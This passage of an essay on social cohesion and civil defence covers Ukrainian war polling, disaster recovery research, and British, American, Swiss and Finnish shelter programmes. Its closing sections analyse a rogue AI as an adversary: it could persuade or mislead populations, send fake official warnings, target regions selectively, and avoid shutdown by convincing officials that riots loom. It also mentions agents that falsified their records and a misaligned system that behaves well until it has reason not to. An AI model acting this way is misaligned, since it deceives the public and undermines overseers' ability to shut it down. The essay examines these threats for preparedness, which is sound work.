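| May–June 2025 | 60% |
| September 2025 | 62% |
| December 2025 | 62% |
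| Late January 2026 | 65% |
| Mid-February 2026 | 52% |
| Early March 2026 | 54% |
| Later in 2026 | 61% |

The polls usually survey about 1,000 people, so each figure has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Most of the small changes in the table could therefore be due to chance, but the 13-point fall in early 2026 is too large for that. At the time, the institute's director, Anton Hrushetskyi, said in Ukrainska Pravda's *Fewer Ukrainians now willing to endure war* (2026) that the fall might be temporary, like the dip in early 2025. The later poll, reported in bne IntelliNews' *Ukrainians' willingness to endure the war rebounds to 61%, KIIS poll finds*, supports this.

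Physical hardship does not explain when readiness to endure fell. The German broadcaster DW notes that the January poll, which found 65% readiness, took place during power cuts and temperatures as low as −25 °C. Readiness fell later, and UNN's *Every second Ukrainian is ready to endure the war* reports that the fall was mainly among people open to a difficult compromise over control of the Donetsk region. Expecting a longer war did not reduce readiness either. Ukrainska Pravda's *Fewer Ukrainians now believe war will end in first half of 2026* (2026) shows that the share expecting peace by mid-2026 fell from 33% in the autumn to 20% in January, while readiness to endure held steady or rose slightly.

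Ukrainians' optimism has fallen much further than their readiness to endure the war. In October 2022, 88% told KIIS that Ukraine would be a prosperous member of the European Union in ten years. By May–June 2025, 43% thought so, and 47% expected a ruined economy and large-scale emigration. UNN reported that in the same poll, more than half of every age group was ready to endure the war for as long as necessary. As in Germany, people could be gloomy about the future and still carry on, although Ukrainians could say what they thought with far less fear.

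People can oppose their government without wanting to give in to the enemy. In Ukraine, trust in the army stayed at 96% in KIIS polls between December 2022 and December 2023, but trust in the government halved from 52% to 26%, and trust in parliament fell from 35% to 15%. In July 2025 thousands of people protested against a law that weakened the country's anti-corruption agencies, and parliament reversed it within days. President Zelensky's trust rating fell from 65% in June to 58% in early August, but readiness to endure the war did not fall with it.

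National unity is harder to measure. In March 2026, readiness to go on ranged from 63% in Kyiv to 43% in the east, according to the news agency RBC-Ukraine. The polls also miss many people who might have answered differently. The analysis site Re: Russia points out that many Ukrainians who doubted the country could resist have gone abroad, and that interviewers cannot reach the occupied areas. Some respondents may give the answer they think others approve of, though survey experiments suggest this bias is small. The polls are good evidence that most people still living under Ukrainian control are prepared to go on, but weaker evidence about everyone who lived in Ukraine in 2022.

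### Do trusting communities cope better?

Some communities are more cohesive than others when a crisis begins. In *Building Resilience* (2012), the political scientist Daniel Aldrich compared recovery after four disasters, from the Tokyo earthquake of 1923 to Hurricane Katrina. He found that places recovered better when they had more social capital, meaning the networks and shared expectations through which people get help from one another. The same networks could also shut people out. In parts of southern India after the 2004 tsunami, well-organised village councils brought in aid but often excluded widows and members of the lowest castes.

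Aldrich and the economist Yasuyuki Sawada also examined deaths in the 2011 tsunami across 133 towns, cities and villages in north-eastern Japan. The share of residents who died ranged from zero to about a tenth. The height of the wave had a large effect, but even allowing for it, places with more social capital had lower death rates. A likely reason is that neighbours knew which elderly people needed help and went to fetch them. However, Aldrich and Sawada used low crime rates as a sign of social capital, and towns with little crime may differ from others in many other ways.

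Studies that follow individuals find similar but modest links between social ties and health. *Neighborhood Ties Reduced Depressive Symptoms in Older Disaster Survivors* compared 3,111 older residents of Iwanuma, Japan, before and after the tsunami hit the city. Among the 336 who lost their ties with neighbours, the average depression score rose from 2.93 to 3.19. It barely changed among people who had no such ties at either time. Becoming depressed may also have led some people to withdraw from their neighbours. *The impact of early social support on subsequent health recovery* (Bui, Anglewicz and VanLandingham, 2021) followed 82 Vietnamese residents of New Orleans. Those with more support soon after Katrina were healthier in 2010, after allowing for their earlier health, but the sample is very small.

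COVID-19 tested whole countries for years. Thomas Bollyky and colleagues (2022) compared 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. Countries whose people trusted the government and each other had fewer infections, after allowing for factors such as age and population density. Pandemic preparedness scores, which rate things such as laboratories and emergency plans, had no meaningful link with infections. Bollyky and colleagues estimated that there might have been 13% fewer infections worldwide if trust in government had been at least as high in every country as in Denmark, and 40% fewer if trust between people had been.

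Those estimates hold only if trust caused the difference. Trusting countries also tend to have less corruption and more competent governments, which may produce both trust and fewer infections. Successful policies can also increase trust. The results suggest that a government should not rely on emergency plans alone, but they do not show that a campaign to raise trust would save the same number of lives.

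### When cohesion held and when it broke

Facing an outside enemy did not stop Germans and Japanese from turning against leaders who could no longer protect them, and confidence fell in both countries as defeat became harder to hide. By contrast, in the poll in which 61% of Ukrainians were ready to endure, 77% thought that Russia was advancing only slowly and with enormous losses, and that Ukraine could still resist effectively. Believing that endurance can achieve something therefore seems important, although people determined to continue may also persuade themselves that they can succeed.

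Solidarity was most fragile where people blamed each other for the harm. Tajik villagers could not be sure which side a neighbour had been on, and residents of Cordova disagreed about Exxon's money. Unequal suffering also weakened solidarity. Japanese people who had been through air raids were more likely than others to say that the burden was unfair and that people had begun to treat each other worse. Early help after the American hurricanes preserved people's trust in each other, which suggests that aid can prevent some of this damage if it comes quickly and reaches everyone.

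Coercion could keep people at work after solidarity had gone. The German and Japanese governments kept most of their people obedient even as public trust in government disappeared. High work attendance and a lack of protest are therefore poor evidence that a society is still united. A government that punishes complaints may not find out that it has lost public support until it needs people to do more than obey.

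## What did civil defence achieve in the Second World War and the Cold War?

During the Second World War, people in Britain openly ignored civil defence plans they disagreed with, so their government learned of their objections sooner than those of Germany and Japan did. British civil defence improved partly as a result. During the Cold War, the United States and Britain prepared for a far worse attack but built little protection for the public, while Switzerland and Finland built shelters for most of their people. No enemy ever tested these programmes, so they show what governments managed to build and maintain, but not how many lives those preparations would have saved.

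### Protection in wartime Britain

About one and a half million British civilians served as wardens, firefighters, rescue workers, ambulance drivers and messengers, and four-fifths of them were part-time volunteers. Wardens told the emergency services where bombs had fallen, and many knew where their neighbours slept, so they could tell rescue parties where to dig. Too few people volunteered for some jobs. After incendiary bombs burned much of the City of London in late December 1940, the government made men aged 16 to 60 watch for fires for 48 hours a month, and soon required women to do the same.

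The quality of these services varied. Rees (2024) found in *Reporting on the Red* that Norwich started slowly but had adequate services for the raids before April 1942. Heavier raids that month exposed several shortcomings and some failures. Rees also points out that the official history, which judged civil defence generally effective, drew on conversations with only a few local councils.

Most people who took shelter did so at home. By the outbreak of war, the government had delivered about 1.5 million Anderson shelters, small steel huts that householders half buried in their gardens. The huts resisted blast, but they were damp and had been designed for short daytime raids. In November 1940, 27% of people in inner London slept in domestic shelters, 9% in public shelters and 4% in Underground stations. The other 60% slept in their ordinary rooms. The Morrison shelter, an indoor alternative,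 was a steel cage that doubled as a table. The RAF Museum's *Air Raid Shelter Protection* reports that the government had distributed half a million by the end of 1941, but the heaviest raids had ended that May.

In February 1941, about one Londoner in five still had no shelter place, according to Spartacus Educational's *Public Air-Raid Shelters*. Some brick street shelters were dangerous because builders had used mortar without cement, and in March the government decided to demolish them. It also introduced better designs, but the RAF Museum notes that street shelters remained unpopular for the rest of the war.

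A wartime estimate gives some idea of how much shelters helped. In December 1940 a survey of several south London boroughs found that only about half the people with a shelter within easy reach used it. The Ministry of Home Security calculated that if all of them had done so, 250 kg bombs would have killed or seriously injured half as many people. Let the risk outside a shelter be 1 and the risk inside be *s*. With half the people inside, the average risk is (1 + *s*)/2. With everyone inside it is *s*, so the ministry's estimate implies that

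*s* = ½ × (1 + *s*)/2, which gives *s* = 1/3.

People in shelters therefore faced about a third as much risk as people outside. This calculation assumes the two groups were otherwise alike and relies on a figure from the ministry responsible for the shelters.

Evacuation had more mixed results. In September 1939 the government moved almost 1.5 million people out of the cities, little more than a third of the number it had planned for. They were mostly schoolchildren and mothers with young children. The government had stopped the receiving areas from spending money on preparations until six days before the war, and many trains brought different groups from those local people expected. In some places, householders walked along lines of children and picked the ones they wanted. No bombs fell for months, and by January 1940 about 900,000 evacuees had gone home, including 88% of the mothers and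 accompanying children.

The government moved another 213,000 unaccompanied children between May and the start of August 1940, as German forces reached the Channel. In *The Encircling Front*, another chapter of his official history, Titmuss argues that evacuation should not count as a failure just because many families stayed, since its value lay in giving mothers and children a way out if they wanted one. This standard is generous, because a scheme that hardly anyone used could also meet it.

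The planners' worst mistake was to prepare for too many deaths and too few homeless people. Graves were one of the few things the government had been willing to fund in advance, preferably trenches deep enough for five rows of bodies. By June 1941 bombing had made about 2.25 million people homeless, at least for a time. The rest centres that took them in were often church halls without enough bedding, hot food or washing facilities. Titmuss reports that the government took civil defence powers away from one London authority and threatened others with similar treatment.

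### How the public changed British policy

Before the war, officials decided against building deep shelters, partly because they feared people who felt safe underground would refuse to come out and work. They also banned sheltering in Underground stations, although Londoners had forced their way past a similar ban in 1917. When the night raids began in September 1940, people bought the cheapest ticket and stayed on the platforms. *Britain Can Take It*, an account by the historian Norman Longmate, puts the number of people sheltering there at 177,000 a night by late September.

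The government gave in, and later added bunks, lavatories and refreshments. A July 1941 newspaper report, *Airraid Shelters* (Papers Past), records 23,000 bunks in the Underground and a gradual fall in the number of people sheltering there. The officials' fear had been groundless, since most people went to work in the morning and many stopped coming once they were used to the raids. Longmate credits Herbert Morrison, who became Home Secretary in October 1940, with restoring public confidence in civil defence within a few weeks by improving the shelters and rest centres.

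Parents forced a similar change in the evacuation scheme. In early 1940 the government distributed nine million leaflets and offered better medical checks and more hostels, but it asked parents to promise not to fetch their children home early. Parents registered fewer than a fifth of the eligible children, and only one in fifty of the householders officials approached agreed to help. An advisory committee wanted to make evacuation compulsory, but the government refused. In June, as France was collapsing, nearly 100,000 schoolchildren left London in six days, mainly because the German army's approach had persuaded their parents.

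### American plans and American money

President Truman set up the Federal Civil Defense Administration (FCDA) in December 1950, a little over a year after the first Soviet atomic test. It could plan, advise and share costs, but states, cities and households had to do most of the work.

Project East River, a ten-volume study that a group of universities completed for the US government in 1952, concluded that civil defence would be manageable only if the armed forces could stop most of the attacking bombers and give cities about an hour's warning. It also recommended spreading out new industry and housing so that a single bomb would destroy less. The Federal Civil Defense Administration could not do either itself, because it did not control the air force or the growth of cities.

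It could, however, try to influence how people behaved. In August 1953 its director, Val Peterson, argued in a *Collier's* article called "Panic: The Ultimate Weapon?" that panic could do more damage than the bomb. Smithsonian magazine's *Would You Pass the Panic-Proof Test?* describes the invented headlines that accompanied the article, including one that announced 40,000 dead in Buffalo. Army-funded researchers had already found very little panic among tornado survivors in Arkansas. The weapons were changing too. *1953. American Civil Defense and the Threat of Thermonuclear War* (2016) is a transcript of an interview that Peterson gave two days before the article's publication date. During the broadcast, one of the interviewers learned that the Soviet Union had announced a hydrogen bomb.

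American cities rehearsed for attack in national drills called Operation Alert from 1954 to 1961. When the sirens sounded, people had to clear the streets for several minutes while officials practised communications and estimated hypothetical casualties. In 1955 President Eisenhower and thousands of federal employees left Washington for emergency sites. New York State made it an offence to refuse to take cover, and police arrested more than two dozen protesters that year, including the Catholic activist Dorothy Day. Hundreds joined the protest in 1960 and more in 1961, after which the government dropped the drills. The drills gave officials some practice but did not provide the public with safer places to go.

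Congress usually granted much less money than presidents requested.

| Budget years | Request | What Congress granted |
|---|---|---|
| 1951–53 | About $1.5 billion | About $150 million |
| 1962, after the Berlin crisis began | $207 million extra | All of it |
| 1963 | $695 million | Less than a fifth |
| 1983 | $252 million | About $150 million |

Some proposals never reached Congress. In 1957 the Gaither committee, a panel of experts advising Eisenhower, recommended spending about $25 billion on shelters against fallout, the radioactive dust from a nuclear explosion. Eisenhower instead left building shelters mainly to householders. A congressional survey in 1960 found only about 1,500 home shelters in 35 states.

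President Kennedy's programme of 1961 was cheaper because it used existing buildings. Surveyors looked for basements and the inner parts of large buildings, which the government marked as shelters and began to stock with food, water and medical supplies. Within a few years the surveyors had found space for more than 100 million people, but many of the shelters never received supplies. The government later stopped replacing the stocks, and much of the food spoiled.

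Kennedy also encouraged families to build their own shelters, which led to an ugly public argument over whether they could keep their neighbours out. In autumn 1961 a Jesuit priest, L. C. McHugh, wrote that a family could justly use force to do so, and other clergy condemned this view. A programme that protected only families with a garden and enough money could weaken the cooperation that survivors would need.

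In the 1970s, officials turned to crisis relocation. If war seemed likely, about 150 million people would leave cities and other probable targets over several days and stay in rural areas. Planners claimed that about 80% of Americans could survive this way. The plan assumed several days of warning, passable roads and small towns able to feed many times their normal population. It also assumed that the enemy would not attack during the evacuation or target the areas where evacuees were staying. More than a hundred local governments refused to take part, and the federal government abandoned the plan in 1985.

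American policy moved from shelters to evacuation, back to shelters and then to evacuation again. Much of this was due to new weapons, since fallout made it dangerous to send people onto open roads and missiles cut the warning time from hours to less than half an hour. But Congress had refused most of the money requested for civil defence even before the Soviet Union had a hydrogen bomb. The 1961 increase followed a frightening crisis, and support fell again within a year or two. States and cities had little reason to spend their own money on a programme that the federal government kept changing and would not fully fund.

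*The Lessons of Civil Defense Federalism for the Homeland Security Era* (Roberts, 2014) notes that civil defence drills and agencies also helped the United States respond to floods, fires and hurricanes.

### Britain's *Protect and Survive*

*Civil Defence is Common Sense* (Hall, 2025) describes how British civil defence had long combined direct measures, such as gas masks and public shelters, with appeals to people to protect themselves. By 1980, little more than the appeals remained. The government had disbanded its volunteer Civil Defence Corps in 1968 and had built no large system of public shelters against nuclear attack.

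Officials had planned to give the booklet *Protect and Survive* to every household if war seemed close, but they published it in May 1980 after journalists drew attention to it. It advised people to whitewash their windows against the heat of the explosion, lean doors against an inner wall to make a refuge, pile earth or heavy furniture around it, and store food and water for 14 days. It also gave instructions for dealing with dead relatives.

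Some of the advice was sound. A thick layer of earth does reduce radiation, and white paint reflects heat. But people were told to protect themselves with doors, and they knew that officials had purpose-built bunkers, which activists had revealed in 1963. Civil defence had been almost forgotten, but the booklet gave critics an argument against the government's nuclear policy. The historian E. P. Thompson replied with a pamphlet called *Protest and Survive*. In 1982 the writer and illustrator Raymond Briggs published *When the Wind Blows*, in which a retired couple carefully follow the official advice and die of radiation sickness. The government called off a national civil defence exercise the same year because many councils would not cooperate.

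### Switzerland and Finland

Swiss voters narrowly rejected a constitutional article on civil defence in 1957 and approved a revised one in 1959. The first building rules came in October 1963, according to the news service Swissinfo, and they are why most Swiss buildings from the following decades contain a fallout shelter. By 2006 there were shelter places for 114% of the population. The Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection (2025) now counts about 370,000 shelters with room for around nine million people, roughly the whole population, though some areas still have too few.

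In the 1950s, Finland made shelters compulsory under apartment blocks and offices. A government count found 50,500 shelters, with room for 4.8 million of the country's 5.5 million people, according to Reuters' *Finland counted its bomb shelters and found 50,500 of them* (2023).

In both countries, building law made shelters part of the ordinary cost of construction, so the number of places grew with every new block of flats, even when nobody expected a war. According to a 1984 official statement cited by Swissinfo, Switzerland spent half a billion francs a year on shelters, or about 78 francs ($33 at the time) per resident. The American federal government spent less than $1 per person on civil defence that year, though the Swiss figure may include money from property owners and local authorities.

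Both countries also conscript men for military service, and Switzerland assigns some of those who are unfit for the army to civil protection. Conscription provides trained staff and probably makes a legal duty to build a shelter seem less strange. There is no good way to separate its effect from that of the building laws.

SFS's *Civil defence shelters must be up to par during crisis* (2022) describes how Finns use shelters for storage and hobbies, though they must be able to clear them within 72 hours. In Helsinki, some large public shelters contain swimming pools and sports halls. A shelter that people use every week is less likely to seem like a waste of money. Owners must have the equipment inspected and maintained at least every ten years.

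### The Cold War objections

Critics said that shelters were futile against thermonuclear weapons, which came later than the bombs dropped on Japan and were much more powerful. Coventry's council stopped its civil defence work in 1954, calling it a waste of time and public money. In 1955 a secret British study estimated that ten thermonuclear bombs could kill 12 million people, nearly a quarter of the population.

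Defenders replied that many people would be far enough away to survive the blast but would then face fallout. Its radiation drops to about a tenth with every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion, so it falls to a tenth of its one-hour level after 7 hours, a hundredth after about two days and a thousandth after about two weeks. American surveyors looked for buildings that would reduce the radiation inside to at most a fortieth of the level outside. A person who would receive a deadly dose of 2,000 roentgens in the open would receive at most 50 in such a building, and would probably not become seriously ill.

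A fallout shelter would do little for someone near the explosion, but it could save a person 100 kilometres away. The case for shelters was therefore stronger in Switzerland, which was neutral and had reason to expect more fallout from strikes on its neighbours than direct hits. For London or New York, critics of shelters had the better argument, and even people who survived two weeks in a shelter might then have found no food, hospitals or clean water.

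Critics also worried that civil defence would make people believe they were safe when they were not. There is little sign that it did. Few Americans built shelters, and *Protect and Survive* frightened people more than it calmed them. But the critics were right that governments sometimes promised protection they could not provide. Britain built faulty street shelters, and the 80% survival rate for crisis relocation depended on many favourable assumptions. People went on avoiding the street shelters after the design had improved, so one failure can discredit later measures that work.

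Critics also feared that civil defence would make leaders more willing to risk nuclear war. An American defence official, T. K. Jones, added to this fear when he told a journalist that people could survive by digging a hole and covering it with doors and earth, and that everyone would make it if there were enough shovels. Crisis relocation carried a further risk that a government emptying its cities might appear to be about to attack. Kennedy had defended shelters as insurance against an enemy's miscalculation, and supporters added that a country with no protection might be easier to blackmail. The record does not settle this dispute. Swiss and Finnish shelters do not seem to have made either country more aggressive, but neither had nuclear weapons. The American programme was probably too weak to give any president much confidence about surviving a war.

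### Why some programmes lasted

A legal duty to build shelters protected the Swiss and Finnish programmes from yearly arguments about money. Both programmes also kept roughly the same aim for decades, while American officials often changed plans before finishing them. Both tried to provide shelter for nearly everyone, which avoided the American quarrel over whether to let the neighbours in. In 1939, a British government inquiry into shelters had likewise advised that areas in equal danger should have equal protection.

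These choices were easier for small, rich countries with a strong sense of danger. The Soviet Union had invaded Finland in 1939, and Switzerland had spent the Second World War surrounded by Germany and its allies. A building law also doesn't guarantee that a programme will last. Sweden had one too, but stopped building new shelters in 2002 because war seemed unlikely. It had shelter places for about 81% of its people in 2006, according to Swissinfo. Switzerland relaxed its rules in 2012, and since then only larger residential buildings have had to include a shelter, according to The Local's *Strong interest in shelters* (2023).

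Old shelters also need repairs. Swissinfo reports that the Swiss authorities want to abandon about 100,000 small private shelters because their ventilation units are more than forty years old and nobody makes replacements. The federal government has decided to invest in ageing public shelters. In Finland, a review of 245 inspections found a few shelters that owners could not have made ready within the 72 hours the law allows, in one case because of a broken sewer valve, according to an interior ministry statement carried by IEU Monitoring (2025).

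Full-scale tests can reveal faults that planners miss. Lucerne had a shelter for 20,000 people in its Sonnenberg motorway tunnels, probably the largest civilian shelter in the world. When the authorities tried to prepare it for use in 1987, the work took days and one of the blast doors would not close properly. The city later reduced the shelter's capacity to 2,000.

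## What changes when the adversary is an AI?

Cold War civil defence prepared people for bombs and radiation. A rogue AI might also do physical damage, but it could talk to the people it was attacking, pose as their officials and work through systems they use every day. It could strike every region at once, and many people might not accept that it was an enemy. No population has faced such an adversary, so the evidence on how people would respond comes from experiments on AI persuasion, from ordinary fraud and from comparisons with past disasters.

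### An adversary that can talk to everyone

An AI can hold a conversation with each enemy civilian, which governments in the Second World War could not do with leaflets and radio broadcasts. Conversation also persuades better than a written message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 adults in the UK, who rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after talking to one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for a particular view. A conversation changed opinions 41 to 52% more than a 200-word message by the same model. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, 36 to 42% of the effect remained.

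Much of the models' persuasive effect came from facts, or claims that sounded like facts. Models instructed to supply information moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models instructed only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than 1 point. But the most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce the least accurate claims. When one version of GPT-4o was instructed to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

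*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports newer experiments in which AI models competed against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics and had paid time to prepare, and the best could win £1,000. The AI models still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. The debaters matched the AI only after coaching, and only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. Under those limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

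These effects fade. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. In a long conflict, though, an AI could come back every month. Suppose that each conversation moves a person by *e* points, that a fraction *k* of this remains a month later, and that the effects add up. After many monthly conversations, the total approaches

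*e* + *ek* + *ek*² + … = *e*/(1 − *k*).

If *e* is 10 and *k* is 0.4, the total is about 17 points, less than twice the effect of a single conversation. Nobody has tested whether the effects add up, and people might tire of the argument.

Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 adults in the UK to discuss a real petition with an AI. In the second of two experiments, the conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The methods that changed the most opinions were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. An AI trying to disrupt a country might therefore achieve more by mobilising the government's opponents than by converting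 its supporters. But signing a petition takes little effort, and the experiment does not show that an AI could talk people into sabotage.

An AI can also strengthen or weaken belief in conspiracy theories. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that three rounds of discussion with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% for at least two months. A 2026 correction by Costello and colleagues lowered the number of believers in the main analysis to 2,044 but left the result much the same.

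In later experiments, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. Nearly all the theories were false, so arguing for the truth gave the AI no clear advantage on average. A second conversation correcting the false claims pushed belief below its starting level. Instructing an ordinary model to use only accurate arguments cut the increase in belief by about two-thirds, but a rogue AI would have no reason to follow such an instruction.

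The volunteers in all these experiments were paid to concentrate on a conversation for several minutes. In a war, people would be tired and frightened, and many might be offline. They might also refuse to listen. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, but being told that an AI wrote a message is very different from learning that the writer has just cut off your electricity. On the other hand, people with no other source of news might listen for longer than the volunteers did. The experiments therefore do not show whether AI persuasion would be stronger or weaker in wartime.

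Wartime Germany and Japan showed that bad news can destroy confidence without a skilled propagandist, and this is probably still true. If a government were concealing its losses, an AI would not need to invent much. It could win people's trust by telling them the truth first, then mix in whatever else it wanted them to believe.

### When a warning may be fake

Criminals already use AI to impersonate the authorities. SC Media's *FBI warns of scammers impersonating agency online* (2026) describes AI-generated videos of senior FBI officials that sent people to fake crime-reporting sites, where scammers collected their details. Cole's *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice* (2026) reports a scam that imitated a particular sheriff. Scammers could use the same technique to imitate a relative asking for help. But impersonation does not require AI. The FBI's *Scammers Impersonating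 Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026) counts nearly 61,000 complaints between January 2025 and July 2026, with losses of more than $1.6 billion. Most of these scams began with an unexpected phone call.

The scammers want money, so they need their victims to believe them. An AI trying to weaken civil defence could benefit even if nobody believed its messages, because enough false alarms would make people ignore real ones. Suppose people receive *f* fake warnings for every real one and cannot tell them apart. The chance that a given warning is real is then

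1/(1 + *f*).

If there are four fake warnings for every real one, a given warning has a 20% chance of being real. Obeying it is worthwhile only if the harm this would prevent in a real attack is more than five times the burden of obeying. Going down to a cellar for an hour would usually pass this test, but leaving home for a month in winter might not. Doubt would therefore most undermine evacuations and other burdensome measures.

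People facing danger usually check with others before they act, as many did in the World Trade Center. Checking would be more useful against an AI that sends fake warnings, but a phone call would no longer be enough, because the AI could fake that too. A neighbour or warden at the door is much harder to fake. London's wartime wardens worked face to face in streets they knew, and that part of civil defence would still work without a secure way to authenticate messages. It would be slow, though, and of little use against an attack that arrived within minutes.

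Withholding information to prevent panic would do more harm than it did in earlier disasters, because if officials said nothing, the only messages in circulation might be fake.

### Disagreement about whether there is an enemy

In a conflict with AI, people could all see that the power was off and still disagree about why, whereas tornado survivors know what destroyed their homes. Some would blame an AI. Others would suspect a foreign government, an incompetent company or politicians who wanted emergency powers. Some might regard the AI as a victim of the shutdown, or as a better ruler than the people fighting it. These conditions resemble those in corrosive communities more than those in which disaster survivors draw together.

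Such disagreement can appear within days. In a survey from the week after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, half of a representative American sample had heard that the attack was staged, and 11% believed it (cited in Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*).

They also tested a remedy by having people who suspected a conspiracy discuss it with an AI that argued against them. They did this within 11 days of the attempt on Trump and about a week after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Belief in the conspiracy fell by about 7 points more, on a 100-point scale, than it did among people who discussed an unrelated subject. Reading a list of known facts had much less effect. Almost nothing was known about Trump's attacker, so the AI relied less on evidence and more on urging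 people to be cautious while information was scarce.

These experiments came closer to a real crisis than the other persuasion experiments, and it is encouraging that the method worked before the facts were clear. But trust in the official explanation of the attempt on Trump did not rise measurably, perhaps because one hardly existed yet. The participants were also in no danger, and they had no reason to suspect that the AI correcting them had carried out the attack.

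Fritz thought that a visible problem and useful work drew survivors together. If people have both, local solidarity may not require them to agree about the cause. Neighbours who argue about AI could still share water and look after each other's children. They would find it much harder to agree on a shutdown that had caused the shortage.

### Depending on systems that may be compromised

Switching off AI systems could remove tools that people use in offices, hospitals and air defence, whereas a country can shoot down enemy bombers without losing anything it needs. Leaving the AI systems on could help the enemy. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week; many of these people would probably ask a chatbot whether chatbots were safe.

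People's own impressions would be a poor guide to whether an AI can be trusted. Costello and colleagues found in experiments that talking to an AI that promoted conspiracy theories increased people's trust in AI. Participants also rated its arguments as stronger than those of an AI that argued against the theories. Records might not settle the question either, since some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified theirs. It would also be hard to tell whether defences built by AI could be trusted.

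Teaching people how AI works may help a little. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested an exercise in which participants played an AI model in training, and found that it reduced the odds that an AI would later persuade them by 42%. If an AI would persuade half of untrained people, it would persuade about 37% of trained people. The result was only just statistically significant. It also combined different kinds of persuasion, including an ethical hotel recommendation, so it does not show that trained people became better at telling good advice from bad.

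One failure could also make people distrust sound systems, as happened with London's brick street shelters. If one hospital's AI system was found to be working for the enemy, patients and doctors elsewhere might refuse to use safe ones. An AI system is harder to verify by testing than a wall, because a misaligned system might behave well until it had a reason not to. Keeping a way to do the work by hand is an older precaution that doesn't depend on judging the AI correctly, but it does require staff who still have the skill.

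### No unaffected region to send help

A rogue AI that had spread through national networks could interrupt payments, power or deliveries in cities and villages on the same day. There might then be no unaffected region to send help, as there is after a storm, and no safer place to go, as there was for Londoners during the Blitz.

Attacking many regions at once would slow repairs, because the regions could not lend each other crews. Suppose ten regions each have 100 repair crews, and an attack leaves a region with 300 crew-weeks of work. If the AI hits one region, the others can lend it 200 crews and the work takes a week. If it hits all ten, none can spare crews, and each needs three weeks. In practice, repairs could take even longer, because the attack would also hold up the fuel and spare parts that crews need.

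The first hours would change least, because survivors could still rescue their neighbours without waiting for outsiders, as they did in Judsonia. The larger difference would come after a week or two, when local people had used up their supplies and energy and nobody had come to relieve them.

Unlike a storm, an AI can choose its targets. It could restore power to one town but not the next, or spare the districts that had voted against a shutdown. In this way, it could deliberately create the kind of resentment over unequal suffering that air raids caused in Japan.

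### Would the attack on cohesion be the war itself?

Ben Zweibelson argues in *Strong Artificial Intelligence* that an AI far more capable than people could win a war without defeating an army. He calls this "phantasmal war", and people might lose one without noticing that it had happened. The AI would flood a society with convincing fakes while disrupting markets and infrastructure, until people could no longer tell what was real. Soldiers would never leave their barracks, because the AI would have distorted whatever normally prompts them to act.

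This theory is about future systems, and Zweibelson accepts that today's AI cannot fight such a war. The experiments support that judgement. Moving an opinion by 13 points is impressive for a short conversation, but it is far from destroying a person's grasp of reality, and corrections worked. In the study by Costello and colleagues, the AI that promoted conspiracy theories changed what people believed but had little effect on the social media posts they were asked to draft.

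History is also evidence against the strongest version of the theory, since most Germans and Japanese kept obeying leaders they no longer trusted. An elected government could not rely on the same coercion, so it would have more trouble maintaining a long blackout against the public's wishes. The theory is also hard to test, because people who had lost a phantasmal war would by definition not know it.

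A more modest version is easier to defend. If leaders are more willing to order a shutdown when they expect people to cope, as Gruetzemacher argues, an AI could protect itself without breaking social cohesion, by persuading a few hundred officials that the public was about to riot. Disaster research suggests that many officials are inclined to believe this anyway.

### Would a non-human enemy unite people?

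The opposite view, that a common threat would unite humanity, is older than modern AI. In a 1987 speech to the United Nations, President Reagan said that the world's differences would quickly vanish if it faced a threat from another planet. Research on the 2005 London bombings gives this view some support. Shared danger brought strangers together on the trains, and an AI that threatened everyone would put all of humanity in that kind of danger.

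Outside attacks sometimes unite a country for a while. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush's approval rating in Gallup polls rose from 51% to 90% in about two weeks, but two years later it was back near 50%. A leader's approval is only a rough sign of unity, but help after disasters also rises quickly and then runs out. Determination to resist has lasted much longer in Ukraine, but Ukrainians know who is attacking them, and most think resistance can work.

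The coronavirus was the closest thing to a recent worldwide non-human enemy. In the summer of 2020, the Pew Research Center asked people in 14 rich countries whether the pandemic had left their country more united or more divided. In Denmark 72% said more united, while in the United States 77% said more divided. When Pew repeated the question in 17 rich economies the following spring, a median of 61% said more divided. The virus had no human supporters, yet people still turned against each other over how dangerous it was and what governments should require of them. How well a country coped seems to have depended more on the trust it had beforehand than on the nature of the threat.

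An AI that attacked openly might unite people more than a virus did, because they would have a target for their anger. But unlike a virus, an AI could bargain. It could offer one government reliable electricity, or promise one army victory over its neighbour, in return for being left alone. If the generosity that Bauer and colleagues found within groups stopped at national borders, people might see such an offer as a chance to save their own side.

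## Which supplies and infrastructure would a society need?

A government can keep networks or power switched off only for as long as its people can live without them. Stocks of food and medicine, along with spare power capacity, therefore make leaders more willing to order a shutdown, as Gruetzemacher argues.

A simple rule shows how reserves widen the choice. Suppose that a rogue AI will kill *L* people with probability *p* unless the government orders a shutdown, that the shutdown is certain to stop it, and that the shutdown itself would kill *C* people. A government that wants to minimise expected deaths should order the shutdown when

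*p* > *C*/*L*.

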